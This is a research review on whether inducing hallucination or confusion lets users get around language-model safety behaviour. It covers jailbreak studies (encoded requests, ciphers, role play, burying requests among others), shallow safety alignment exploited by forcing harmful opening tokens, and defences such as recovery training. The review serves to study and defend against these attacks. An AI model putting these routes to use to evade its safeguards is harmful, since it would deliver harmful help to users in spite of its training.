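# Induced Hallucination and Confusion as a Route Around Language Model Safety Behaviour

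## Hallucination, confusion and safety training

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train the model further to turn it into an assistant. Part of this further training, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and keep to set limits, and this conduct is called its safety behaviour. Language models also hallucinate, which means they produce fluent text that is false, or that has no basis in the input or in what they learned in training. It is not obvious that hallucination and refusal are related, since hallucination seems to be a problem of accuracy and refusal a problem of conduct.

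Suppose a user pastes in a four-paragraph letter and asks an assistant to summarise the sixth paragraph. A reliable assistant replies that the letter has no sixth paragraph, whereas a model that hallucinates writes a plausible-sounding summary of the missing text. The invented summary is harmless, but it raises the question of whether the state that produced it also makes the model less likely to refuse if the user's next request is one it normally refuses.

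*Using Hallucinations to Bypass GPT4's Filter* (Lemkin, 2024) started the discussion by claiming that an induced hallucination can make a safety-trained model behave as it did before that training. The paper shows individual transcripts as evidence but does not measure a success rate.

### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product of single steps, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out:

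P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so the first words of an invented paragraph shape the rest just as the user's words do. A refusal is also a string of tokens, one that was more probable than a compliant answer, and the model has no separate step for approving or blocking what it has written. Companies do add filters, but these are separate from the model itself, which is what the question about confusion concerns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports agent tests that the company ran without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

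A language model first represents each token as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers refines step by step (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from the current position and all earlier ones, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works only on the current position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this total as a shared channel that, at any layer, equals the token's starting numbers plus everything attention and the MLPs have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. An instruction at the top of a long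 conversation can therefore affect a token thousands of positions later only if attention carries information forward from it, either directly or through the positions in between.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a token. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. "Neuron" can mean any single activation, but *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses the word only for those in the middle of an MLP, because earlier work had found interpretable features there. Single neurons are still often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for directions, which are combinations of activations that rise and fall with one concept. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, or steer the model by adding a direction to its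 activations and observing how its behaviour changes. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers have to intervene to learn whether the model uses it.

Researchers have found such a direction for refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusal may not fully capture how the model represents refusal. Confusion might therefore change the model's behaviour without affecting the known refusal direction, and a study that looks only at that direction would miss the effect.

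### From base model to assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of text and is scored only on how well it predicts the next token. Models became good at this early. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on the same web text and found people consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Given a question, it may write an answer, or more questions if the text looks like a quiz sheet. It may write a refusal where one fits the document, but it does not refuse consistently.

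Safety training builds that practice. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's judgements of rival answers into a reward signal used to adjust the weights. After this training, the likely continuation of a harmful request is a refusal. The model keeps the same layers, which still hold most of what it learned in pre-training. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports that a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training did better than the previous model, Claude Opus 5, at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign, which gives some idea of how much a model's abilities can differ from its conduct. This picture of a learned practice on top of older abilities makes it plausible that confusion could bring back base-model behaviour. There are competing theories about why such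 a practice should fail on some inputs and not on others.

Pre-training also explains a good deal of hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from 2023, derives lower bounds on how often a model that predicts text well must produce falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. It adds that later training can lower this rate but makes the model less calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match actual frequencies less closely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the falsehoods to ordinary classification error, since a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will sometimes produce false ones. They argue that the falsehoods persist after later training because of how tests are graded. If a test gives one mark for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know",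 a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* marks on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero.

On this account, a model that invents a fact is behaving as its training shaped it to, so there is no particular reason to expect its refusals to weaken at the same time. The claim that hallucination opens a way around safety behaviour must therefore refer to a more specific kind of hallucination.

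### What the word "hallucination" covers

The usual definitions are broad. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, counts any output that appears credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the context, and divides such output into 11 fine-grained categories. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates conflict with world knowledge from conflict with the instructions, the examples in the prompt or the model's own earlier text. For the present question it is more useful to distinguish a false fact, an invented input and a mistaken belief about the task or situation. ("Belief" is shorthand here for how a model's activations and output treat the situation.)

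A false fact is an error such as a wrong date or a reference to an article that does not exist. A model may make this kind of error even when it fully understands the task, the instructions and the user's text.

With invented input, the model treats something absent as present, like the sixth paragraph of the letter. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists this separately from factual errors and false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card, Anthropic tested for it with two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked for work with tools the model did not have, and the other referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders. The summary reports that Mythos Preview, a very capable model, avoided hallucination in 84.8% of cases, so it misrepresented what it had been given in roughly 15%.

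Models make the same error on a larger scale with images. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions from 20 categories about images they had not been given. On average, the tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With added instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation. Training data never contain absent or mismatched images, and a model that ignores the image and answers from the question alone can come close to the lowest attainable training loss. More data of the same kind would not distinguish such a model from one that uses the image. When the image is missing at test time, the model answers as if it had been given the kind of image that usually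 accompanies the question.

Asadi and colleagues argue that describing an image that was never supplied differs in kind from ordinary hallucination. A model that makes up a citation for an essay invents a detail within a valid frame, since there really is an essay to write. When a model describes a missing X-ray, the frame itself is false and everything that follows depends on it, so the invented input comes close to being a mistaken belief about the situation. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 without images under two conditions. In one, the prompt let the model proceed as if an image were there. In the other, they told the model there was no image and asked it to guess. It performed markedly worse in the second condition, which they cautiously interpret as a switch to a more conservative way of responding.

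If that reading is right, how a model interprets its situation can change how it answers in general, as well as the single answer. Such a change might plausibly affect refusal, but the study does not show that it does. In one experiment, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. They counted safety refusals in the same category as empty answers and replies that noted the missing image, so readers cannot tell from those counts whether the false frame made safety refusals rarer.

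Mistaken beliefs about the task matter most in agents, which are systems in which a language model acts through tools. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a separate work despite the similar name, defines hallucination in agents as action that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or what the agent currently observes. For example, an agent might carry on as though a failed step had succeeded. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents as guided by an internal belief state, so an error in that state affects what the agent does as well as what it says. An agent can also lose track of a limit the user set at the start, just as it can lose track of any other instruction.

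### Confusion and incoherence

Here, a model is confused when it has lost track of, or is mistaken about, its task, its instructions or its situation. Inventing an input often counts as confusion, but getting a fact wrong is not enough on its own.

A model can be badly wrong about its situation and still produce competent work, so confusion is also different from incoherence, where the output is broken sentences, looping fragments or text unrelated to anything. The summary of the sixth paragraph, for example, may be excellent prose. In the missing-image experiments, models with no picture kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy across six benchmarks, and their written reasoning was not noticeably different from reasoning about a real picture. Much of that accuracy came from questions whose answers can be worked out from the text alone.

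An incoherent model may be useless without being unsafe, because it can fail to refuse a harmful request and still give no useful answer. Souly and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, made this distinction central to the study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. A model gives useful harmful information only if it complies with the request and can answer it competently, and their scoring method measures the two together. They also found that jailbreaks which got past safety training tended to reduce the model's abilities, so evaluators who looked mainly for the absence of a refusal overstated the danger by a wide margin. Mei and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, use a benchmark called BabyBLUE to argue that an answer that looks like a safety failure may be a hallucination, too unreliable to help anyone do harm.

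Confusion can be a route around safety behaviour only if there is a range of disturbance in which the model stops refusing but remains competent. A slight disturbance may change nothing, while a heavy one may make the model incoherent, as happens with some models when long repetition makes them abandon the task. Whether there is a usable range in between, and how wide it is, will vary with the model and the type of disturbance, so it has to be measured.

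### What a convincing test needs

A transcript can show that a model once produced a harmful answer after a confusing input, but not that the confusion caused it. To establish the cause, researchers have to give the same model the same harmful request many times, both with and without the confusion, and compare the rates of harmful answers.

The comparison matters because the rate without confusion is seldom zero. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that many studies find high success rates for their unmodified harmful prompts, often because the prompts are not really harmful. The rate also varies between models. In Anthropic's agent tests, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared, and the highest rate of helping with legitimate and dual-use security work. A 20% compliance rate under confusion would be alarming in a model that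 otherwise complies 1% of the time, but would show no apparent effect of confusion if the model's usual rate were also 20%. A good control would also match the confusing material in length and oddity, since a long or strange prompt might change the refusal rate without confusing the model.

The test also needs a measure of confusion that does not depend on the harmful answer. Without one the argument is circular, because compliance is both the only evidence of confusion and the thing confusion is supposed to explain. Researchers can get much of this measure from harmless questions that check whether the model can still state its task, report its instructions correctly and detect that the sixth paragraph is missing. They could also use a probe on the activations, if they have checked it against behaviour. They can then test whether refusal falls as confusion rises, and whether it holds in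 runs where the same input did not confuse the model. If refusal drops just as far in those runs, something other than confusion is causing the drop. The input may then be a direct attack, which uses orders, persuasion or trickery to get the model to comply with a harmful request that it still processes as a request.

Finally, someone has to check that the output is really harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) credits Cai and colleagues with separating a violation of safeguards from an informative and reliable response, and a confused model may well produce the violation without the information. Since human review is slow, most studies leave the check to an automatic judge, and the judge's errors can create an effect out of nothing. If a fraction α of answers is truly harmful, the judge will on average report

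measured rate = α × (true-positive rate) + (1 − α) × (false-positive rate).

In an invented example, 5% of answers are harmful with or without confusion, and the judge detects 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the unconfused model's harmless answers, the measured rate of harm is about 9%. Rambling answers that contain no refusal are easier to misjudge, so the judge might wrongly flag 25% of the confused model's harmless answers. The measured rate would then be about 28%. Confusion would appear to triple the rate of harmful answers, although the true rate would still be 5%.

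## Why confusion might weaken safety behaviour, and how it differs from a direct attack

Refusals can fail for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different defence. In a direct attack, someone who wants a harmful answer may order the model to ignore its limits, argue that the request is legitimate, or disguise the request so that it no longer resembles the ones the model learned to refuse. A confused model would instead fail to refuse because it had lost track of the task as a whole.

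### Four routes to a harmful answer

To tell the routes apart, researchers can check whether the model registers the harm, whether it still holds its task, and whether its output matches the request. Here, a model registers harm if its activations carry the information that the request is harmful, and it holds its task if its output still follows the instructions in force. The answers in the table are predictions from the definitions of the routes, and experiments could contradict them.

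| Route | Does the model register the harm? | Does it hold its task? | Does the output match the request? | Defence that should help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training to keep limits when a user orders the model to drop them |
| Persuasion | Yes, but the prompt supplies a reason to discount it | Yes | Yes | Judging the request separately from the reasons offered for it |
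| Disguise | Partly or not at all | Yes | Yes, if the model can decode the request | Safety training and filters that cover every form the model can read |
| Confusion | Uncertain | No, or only in part | Often not | Restoring the task, or ending the conversation |

Persuasion and confusion should have different effects on harmless work. A model persuaded by a false claim about the user can still summarise a letter correctly, because the claim bears on only one request. A confused model should also make mistakes on harmless tasks in the same conversation, such as summarising a paragraph that does not exist. If refusals fall but the model does harmless work as well as before, confusion is an unlikely explanation.

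The input's content should also matter differently for an argument than for confusing material. An argument depends on its meaning, so shuffling its sentences should stop it from working. Confusing material contains no argument, so two confusing inputs with nothing else in common should weaken refusals about equally if they disorient the model to the same degree.

Reminding a model of its original instructions should help if confusion has made it lose track of them, but do little if it has been persuaded, because it still has them. A filter that searches documents for hidden commands might catch an order but miss text that only disorients the model. An output filter could block harmful answers produced by any of these routes, so its success would not show which one was the cause.

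It is unclear whether a confused model still represents a harmful request as harmful. If it does not, a probe trained to detect harmfulness would fail along with the refusal. If it does but complies anyway, the probe could still flag the request. This second case is possible because models seem to encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual account of why direct attacks work, and proposed two ways for safety training to fail. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety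 training does, so the model can understand requests in forms in which it never learned to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues tested this account on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts from the developers' safety testing, and another 317 for the strongest attacks. They labelled each output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or "unclear", but did not score the answers for accuracy. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% of the 32 prompts when they were unmodified, and Claude v1.3 to none. Adding an instruction that made refusal an unlikely continuation raised GPT-4's rate to 22%, while a variant with innocuous wording raised it only to 6%. The best combination of techniques reached 94% on GPT-4, and at least one technique worked for each of the 32 prompts on each model.

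These rates are for models from early 2023 and are not estimates for current ones. Later papers still use the explanation, mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for it from attacks that combine several techniques. Its hypothesis is that a model may resist each technique alone but fail when the combination falls outside what safety training covered.

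Competing objectives explain orders and persuasion well, and mismatched generalisation does the same for disguise. Mismatched generalisation explains confusion only in part, because a disguise works only if the model understands it. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers 34% of the time and no unclear ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the same inputs, giving unclear outputs 91% of the time and on-topic answers 3% of the time. More capable models can therefore be more vulnerable to disguise, which is why Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the models they protect. By contrast, a more capable model should be harder to confuse with a given input. The missing-image experiments suggest that this protection has limits, because very capable models also described pictures that nobody had supplied.

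Confusion would show up mainly among the unclear outputs. With a cipher that GPT-4 could only partly read, 62% of its outputs were unclear and 16% were on-topic answers. In one case, GPT-4 misread a question about where to buy unlicensed guns and gave a harmless answer, a list of websites for unlicensed fonts. An evaluator who treated every non-refusal as a safety failure would have counted this answer as one.

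#### Where the routes overlap

Some of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tested look like confusion. One of them placed the harmful request among unrelated requests, and it produced on-topic answers 44% of the time from GPT-4 and 47% from Claude v1.3. Only 6% of GPT-4's outputs were unclear, and none of Claude's. In nearly every case the model either refused the harmful request or answered it, so it had not lost track of the request. That pattern fits mismatched generalisation better than confusion.

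Role play lies between persuasion and confusion. A model has only accepted a framing if it plays a character while its output still reflects the real conversation, but it is confused in the sense used here if it treats the fiction as its actual situation. The same prompt might do either, depending on the model. In Wei and colleagues' study, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack and even refused a harmless control request in that form. They linked this to evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. It remained vulnerable to the other kinds of attack, so training against one route may leave the others open.

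Lemkin, whose claim began the discussion of induced hallucination, stresses that his method differs from a direct order because it does not instruct the model to override its training. But the method also uses unusually written text, and Wei and colleagues had already shown with encoded requests that such text can lower refusals even when the model reads it correctly. The unusual writing could therefore explain Lemkin's transcripts by disguising the requests, without any hallucination. To test this, an experimenter would have to keep the unusual writing and remove the hallucination.

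The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out to distinguish hallucinations from jailbreaks by intent and by what triggers them. A person's intent is useful for assigning blame, but a garbled document has the same effect on a model whether someone garbled it by accident or on purpose. The survey also calls jailbreaking a "structural hallucination", on the grounds that incomplete training data and ambiguous language make errors unavoidable. Even if some errors are unavoidable, a false date and a failed refusal may have different causes.

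Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 for invented personal details about themselves, which safety training discourages. Neither model complied with the plain requests, but several attacks got both to do so. The test used only two such prompts, so it is little more than a demonstration. It suggests that weakening a model's safety behaviour can allow hallucination, whereas the claim about confusion requires hallucination to weaken safety behaviour.

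### Safety training that acts on the first tokens

A later account gives confusion a more specific way to work. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment. For a harmful answer *h* to a request *x*, it helps to separate the first token from the rest:

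P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Suppose that before safety training the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.8, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.4. Training could cut this to 0.0008 by lowering only the first factor, to 0.001. The model would then look very safe in ordinary tests, but if anything caused the answer to begin with h₁, the probability of the rest would still be 0.8.

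Qi and colleagues found several signs of this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, two small assistants whose base models are also available. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. GPT-4 judged the base models' answers harmful 68.6% of the time for Llama and 85.4% for Gemma. When the researchers made the base models start with a refusal phrase, the most effective phrase reduced these rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. A base model already continues a refusal naturally, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers just by making the opening words of a refusal likely.

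The researchers also compared the assistants with their base models token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *P* departs from another, *Q*:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Along harmful answers, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. When the researchers forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful output 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens the figure was 57.0%.

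Training helps explain this. People who write example answers do not normally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers it generates itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it would need to recover from.

Confusion could weaken refusals through this gap even if the model can still recognise harm. A model that has been continuing an invented paragraph may open its next answer with more of the same instead of a refusal. If safety training has little influence after the opening, the model is then unlikely to return to a refusal. This seems the simplest explanation, but the experiments with forced openings do not test it directly, because they used openings taken from harmful answers, and a confused opening need not point towards harm. The model would also have to retain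 enough of the harmful request to answer it.

If the explanation is right, deeper safety training should protect confused models too. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. The rate of harmful output after five forced tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and after forty tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The researchers note that the new examples were not coherent natural language. The model had therefore learned to recover from a kind of text that its earlier training was unlikely to contain, which makes it more plausible that models can be trained to recover from confusion.

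Later work has deepened the effect in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a staged training method and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Total suppression was about three times as large as with a standard method, and average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Shallowness therefore results from particular training methods, and a theory of confusion that depends on it may not apply to a model trained differently.

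A model with shallow safety behaviour may also still have the information it needs to recognise harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's assessment of harm remains readable far into a harmful answer. When tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn were inserted, the assessment was much clearer at those tokens than at the tokens of the answer itself, and it grew clearer as the answer went on. A probe at these inserted tokens might therefore detect harm after the model has stopped refusing, but whether it would do so in a model that no longer tracks whose turn it is remains an open question.

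The wording of refusals is another weakness. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split each refusal in safety data into a stock statement and a reason for refusing. Training on the stock statements encouraged models to rely on superficial cues in the request, while training on the reasons alone reduced mistaken refusals with little loss of safety. If superficial cues trigger a refusal, material that crowds out or alters those cues could prevent the refusal even though the model still understands the request. This would look like confusion in a test that measured only refusals.

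### Does a confused model revert to its base model?

Lemkin claims that a hallucinating model reverts to its earlier behaviour. A prompt does not change the model's weights, so reversion can only mean that, on certain inputs, the assistant assigns nearly the same probabilities to possible next tokens as its base model would.

On an input unlike anything in its safety training, an assistant might behave much as its base model does. One reason is the training objective of InstructGPT, on which Wei and colleagues say GPT-4 is based. It penalises departures from the base model and rewards the model for continuing to predict pre-training text, which discourages changes larger than the reward requires. Another reason is that safety training can be shallow, leaving the two models similar after the first few tokens of a response.

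Alternatively, confusion may put the model in a state that no stage of training covered. The weight changes made after pre-training would then act on unfamiliar activations in ways that nobody selected for. The model could behave like neither the base model nor the normal assistant. It might keep following instructions but stop refusing, stop doing both, or refuse more than usual.

Known results on direct attacks suggest that a model loses part of its assistant behaviour rather than returning fully to the base model. When GPT-4 answered an encoded request, it decoded the message and replied on topic, so it was still following instructions as an assistant does, and only the refusal was missing. Results for small models also suggest that an assistant without refusals can be more harmful than its base. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six steps its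 rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, above the base model's 68.6%. The comparison is imperfect because this training also taught the model to give harmful answers, but it shows why a high rate of harmful answers is poor evidence that a model has reverted to its base.

A better test would give the assistant and its base model the same input and measure the KL divergence between their predictions for the first few tokens of the answer. Later tokens are less useful because the two models' predictions are often similar there even without confusion. For harmful requests, the divergence at the opening tokens is normally large. If confusion makes the assistant revert to base-model behaviour, the divergence should shrink towards zero as confusion increases. If confusion instead puts the assistant in a state that safety training did not cover, the divergence should stay large even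 though the assistant no longer refuses.

The style of the output offers a rougher check. A confused model that has reverted to base-model behaviour should sometimes answer a question with more questions, or continue writing in the user's voice. Polite, well-organised answers in the usual assistant format would count against reversion. Lemkin's transcripts come from proprietary models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet. Outsiders generally cannot run the base versions of these models, so other researchers cannot easily make either comparison.

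The answer would affect which defence to use. If confused models revert to base-model behaviour, developers would have to make the base model safer, for instance by working on values during pre-training, which Wei and colleagues suggest as a remedy for competing objectives. If confusion instead puts models in a state that safety training did not cover, developers could extend that training to conversations in which the task has gone wrong. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples make the second approach look feasible, at least for small models and for failures similar to those in the examples.

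### Hallucination and jailbreaks as related optimisation problems

In *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to connect the two subjects mathematically. They describe a jailbreak as an attempt to change the probabilities of output tokens, and a hallucination as a misdirection of attention. They write a loss for each, which is a number that an optimiser tries to make small, and argue that the two losses behave alike.

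The jailbreak loss is small when the model is likely to produce a chosen harmful output *y\**:

L_jailbreak = −log P(y\* | input).

For the hallucination loss, let A(i, j) be the share of attention that output position *i* gives to input position *j*, so that the shares for each *i* add up to one. The researchers pick a target position *t* and define

L_hallucination = Σᵢ [ −log A(i, t) + λ Σ_{j≠t} log A(i, j) ].

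The term with A(i, t) rewards attention to the target. The other term penalises attention to anything else, with weight λ.

This is a narrow account of hallucination, because the loss does not measure truth. A model that attends closely to the one word it needs for a correct answer gets the same low score as a model that attends closely to a misleading word. The loss also leaves out hallucinations in which the model attends to the right text but lacks the information to answer. At best, the loss describes how attention can become fixed on one place, which may or may not lead to a false statement.

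#### The two propositions

According to the first proposition, similar loss convergence, the two losses approach the same limit under three conditions. The first is that the attention given to every other position shrinks to nothing relative to the target. The second is that the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, similarly shrink for all other tokens relative to that of the target token. The third is that λ goes to zero faster than the relative logits.

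The second proposition, gradient consistency in attention redistribution, compares the gradients of the hallucination and jailbreak losses. These gradients show how each loss changes when the input changes slightly, and both contain a common term that describes how attention shifts between positions. According to the proposition, when λ is large enough, the dominant part of the hallucination gradient aligns with that of the jailbreak gradient.

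One proposition therefore needs λ to vanish and the other needs it to be large. A simple case shows how much this matters. Take one output position that gives 0.9 of its attention to the target and 0.1 to a single other position. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, λ = 0 | −log 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Hallucination, λ = 1 | −log 0.9 + log 0.1 | −2.197 |
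| Hallucination, λ = 100 | −log 0.9 + 100 × log 0.1 | −230.2 |
| Jailbreak, with probability 0.9 for the harmful output | −log 0.9 | 0.105 |

At λ = 0 the two losses are equal because both are the negative logarithm of 0.9. This is little evidence about language models, since any two shares of 0.9 would give equal losses. Once λ is above zero, the hallucination loss falls without limit as attention to the other position approaches zero, but the jailbreak loss cannot fall below zero. The losses therefore cannot converge in the range where the gradients are supposed to align. The two propositions thus describe different hallucination losses, and together they do not establish one shared problem.

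Another problem is that the proof of convergence sets the difference between the losses to zero, solves for the attention that would make them equal, and concludes that they converge, without showing that models satisfy this condition. The assumptions about logits also do not guarantee a small jailbreak loss. If the target token has a logit of 10 and the other 31,999 tokens in the vocabulary have logits of zero, the target's probability is only about 0.41 and the loss is about 0.90. For the loss to approach zero, the target's logit must also grow, which the proposition does not require.

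The result about gradients is easier to accept but less informative. In the model that Jin and colleagues analyse, the input affects the output through attention, so by the chain rule the gradient of any loss on the output contains terms for how attention changes. This would also be true of a loss that rewarded a correct answer or a refusal. The presence of these terms in both gradients therefore cannot by itself show that hallucinations and jailbreaks have a common cause. The relevant comparison is how each loss weights them.

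#### What the optimisation experiments measured

Jin and colleagues tested their propositions on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models with about seven billion parameters that accept images and text. They took 50 commonsense questions and optimised the inputs for 80 steps towards preset targets, with the image input switched off. Both losses fell, and attention and output probabilities became more concentrated on their targets. They describe the method as maximising the hallucination loss, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in both losses.

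Falling loss curves are weak evidence, because an optimiser is designed to reduce the loss. The gradient measurements are more interesting. The researchers compared the gradients of the two losses at λ = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They also compared the rank order of the gradients' entries. Both measures stayed above 0.93. On MiniGPT-4, the cosine similarity rose from 0.934 at λ = 0.1 to 0.968 at λ = 100.

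The paper reports no similarity values for an unrelated loss, such as one for a harmless answer of the same length, so readers cannot tell how much of the high similarity is specific to hallucinations and jailbreaks. The commonsense questions are also a limitation because models do not normally refuse them. Moving a model towards a preset output on such a question does not show that the attack weakened its refusal behaviour.

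### Would general caution explain the cross-effects?

The strongest evidence in Jin and colleagues' paper comes from tests of defences. They applied two remedies for hallucination, OPERA and visual contrastive decoding (VCD), and two prompts designed to resist jailbreaks, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static. Each defence improved results on both hallucination and jailbreaks. The table gives the share of correct answers on HallusionBench, a test on which models often hallucinate, and the success rate of FigStep, an attack that delivers harmful requests through images.

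| Model and measure | No defence | OPERA | VCD | Goal Prioritization | AdaShield-Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, correct answers | 19.6% | 42.8% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 30.2% |
| MiniGPT-4, correct answers | 15.2% | 41.2% | 33.2% | 30.4% | 28.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, successful attacks | 82.2% | 34.8% | 30.6% | 36.4% | 27.8% |
| MiniGPT-4, successful attacks | 74.8% | 27.4% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 23.6% |

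On MiniGPT-4, a remedy for hallucination cut the jailbreak success rate from 74.8% to 25.2%, almost as much as the best jailbreak defence did. A second attack and a second hallucination test gave similar results. These effects are large and hold whether or not the two propositions are correct, but they might have a cause other than a shared weakness.

One possible explanation is general caution. A model that checks its input more carefully, or commits to an answer less readily, may make fewer false claims and also comply with fewer harmful requests. The jailbreak defences seem likely to work this way. Goal Prioritization tells the model to write down its thoughts before its final answer, and AdaShield-Static tells it to examine the image and text carefully. Either instruction could improve answers about images even if jailbreaks and hallucinations had nothing else in common.

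Refusing nearly everything out of caution does not fit the results, because correct answers became more frequent and a refusal would not normally count as correct. A moderate increase in refusals remains possible. A model can refuse often and still hallucinate little. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a benchmark on which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted in one task, but wrongly refused 56.77% of answerable questions. Jin and colleagues do not report how often their defended models refused harmless requests, which would best test this explanation.

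General caution is a less natural explanation for the hallucination remedies, which contain no safety instructions. VCD runs the model once with the original image and once with a noisy copy, then combines the scores for each possible next token:

combined score = (1 + α) × score with the original image − α × score with the noisy image,

where α sets the strength of the correction. The idea is to reduce the weight of words that the model would predict without seeing the picture properly. A companion rule removes tokens that the original run considered too unlikely.

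Two later studies cast doubt on whether this repairs hallucination at all. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on yes-or-no questions about objects in images and found that VCD mostly shifted answers from "no" to "yes". Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set where the model had been answering "no" too often, but fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on another where it already tended to answer "yes". Prompting the model to answer "yes" where possible improved accuracy about as much as contrastive decoding did.

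In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) then tested whether VCD targets hallucinations. If it did, its correction should push harder against false "yes" answers than against true ones. The size of the correction separated the two with a score of 0.523, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. In image descriptions, most of the improvement came from the companion rule, which made the model choose its most probable token more often. Replacing the correction with random numbers of a similar size left the scores unchanged or better.

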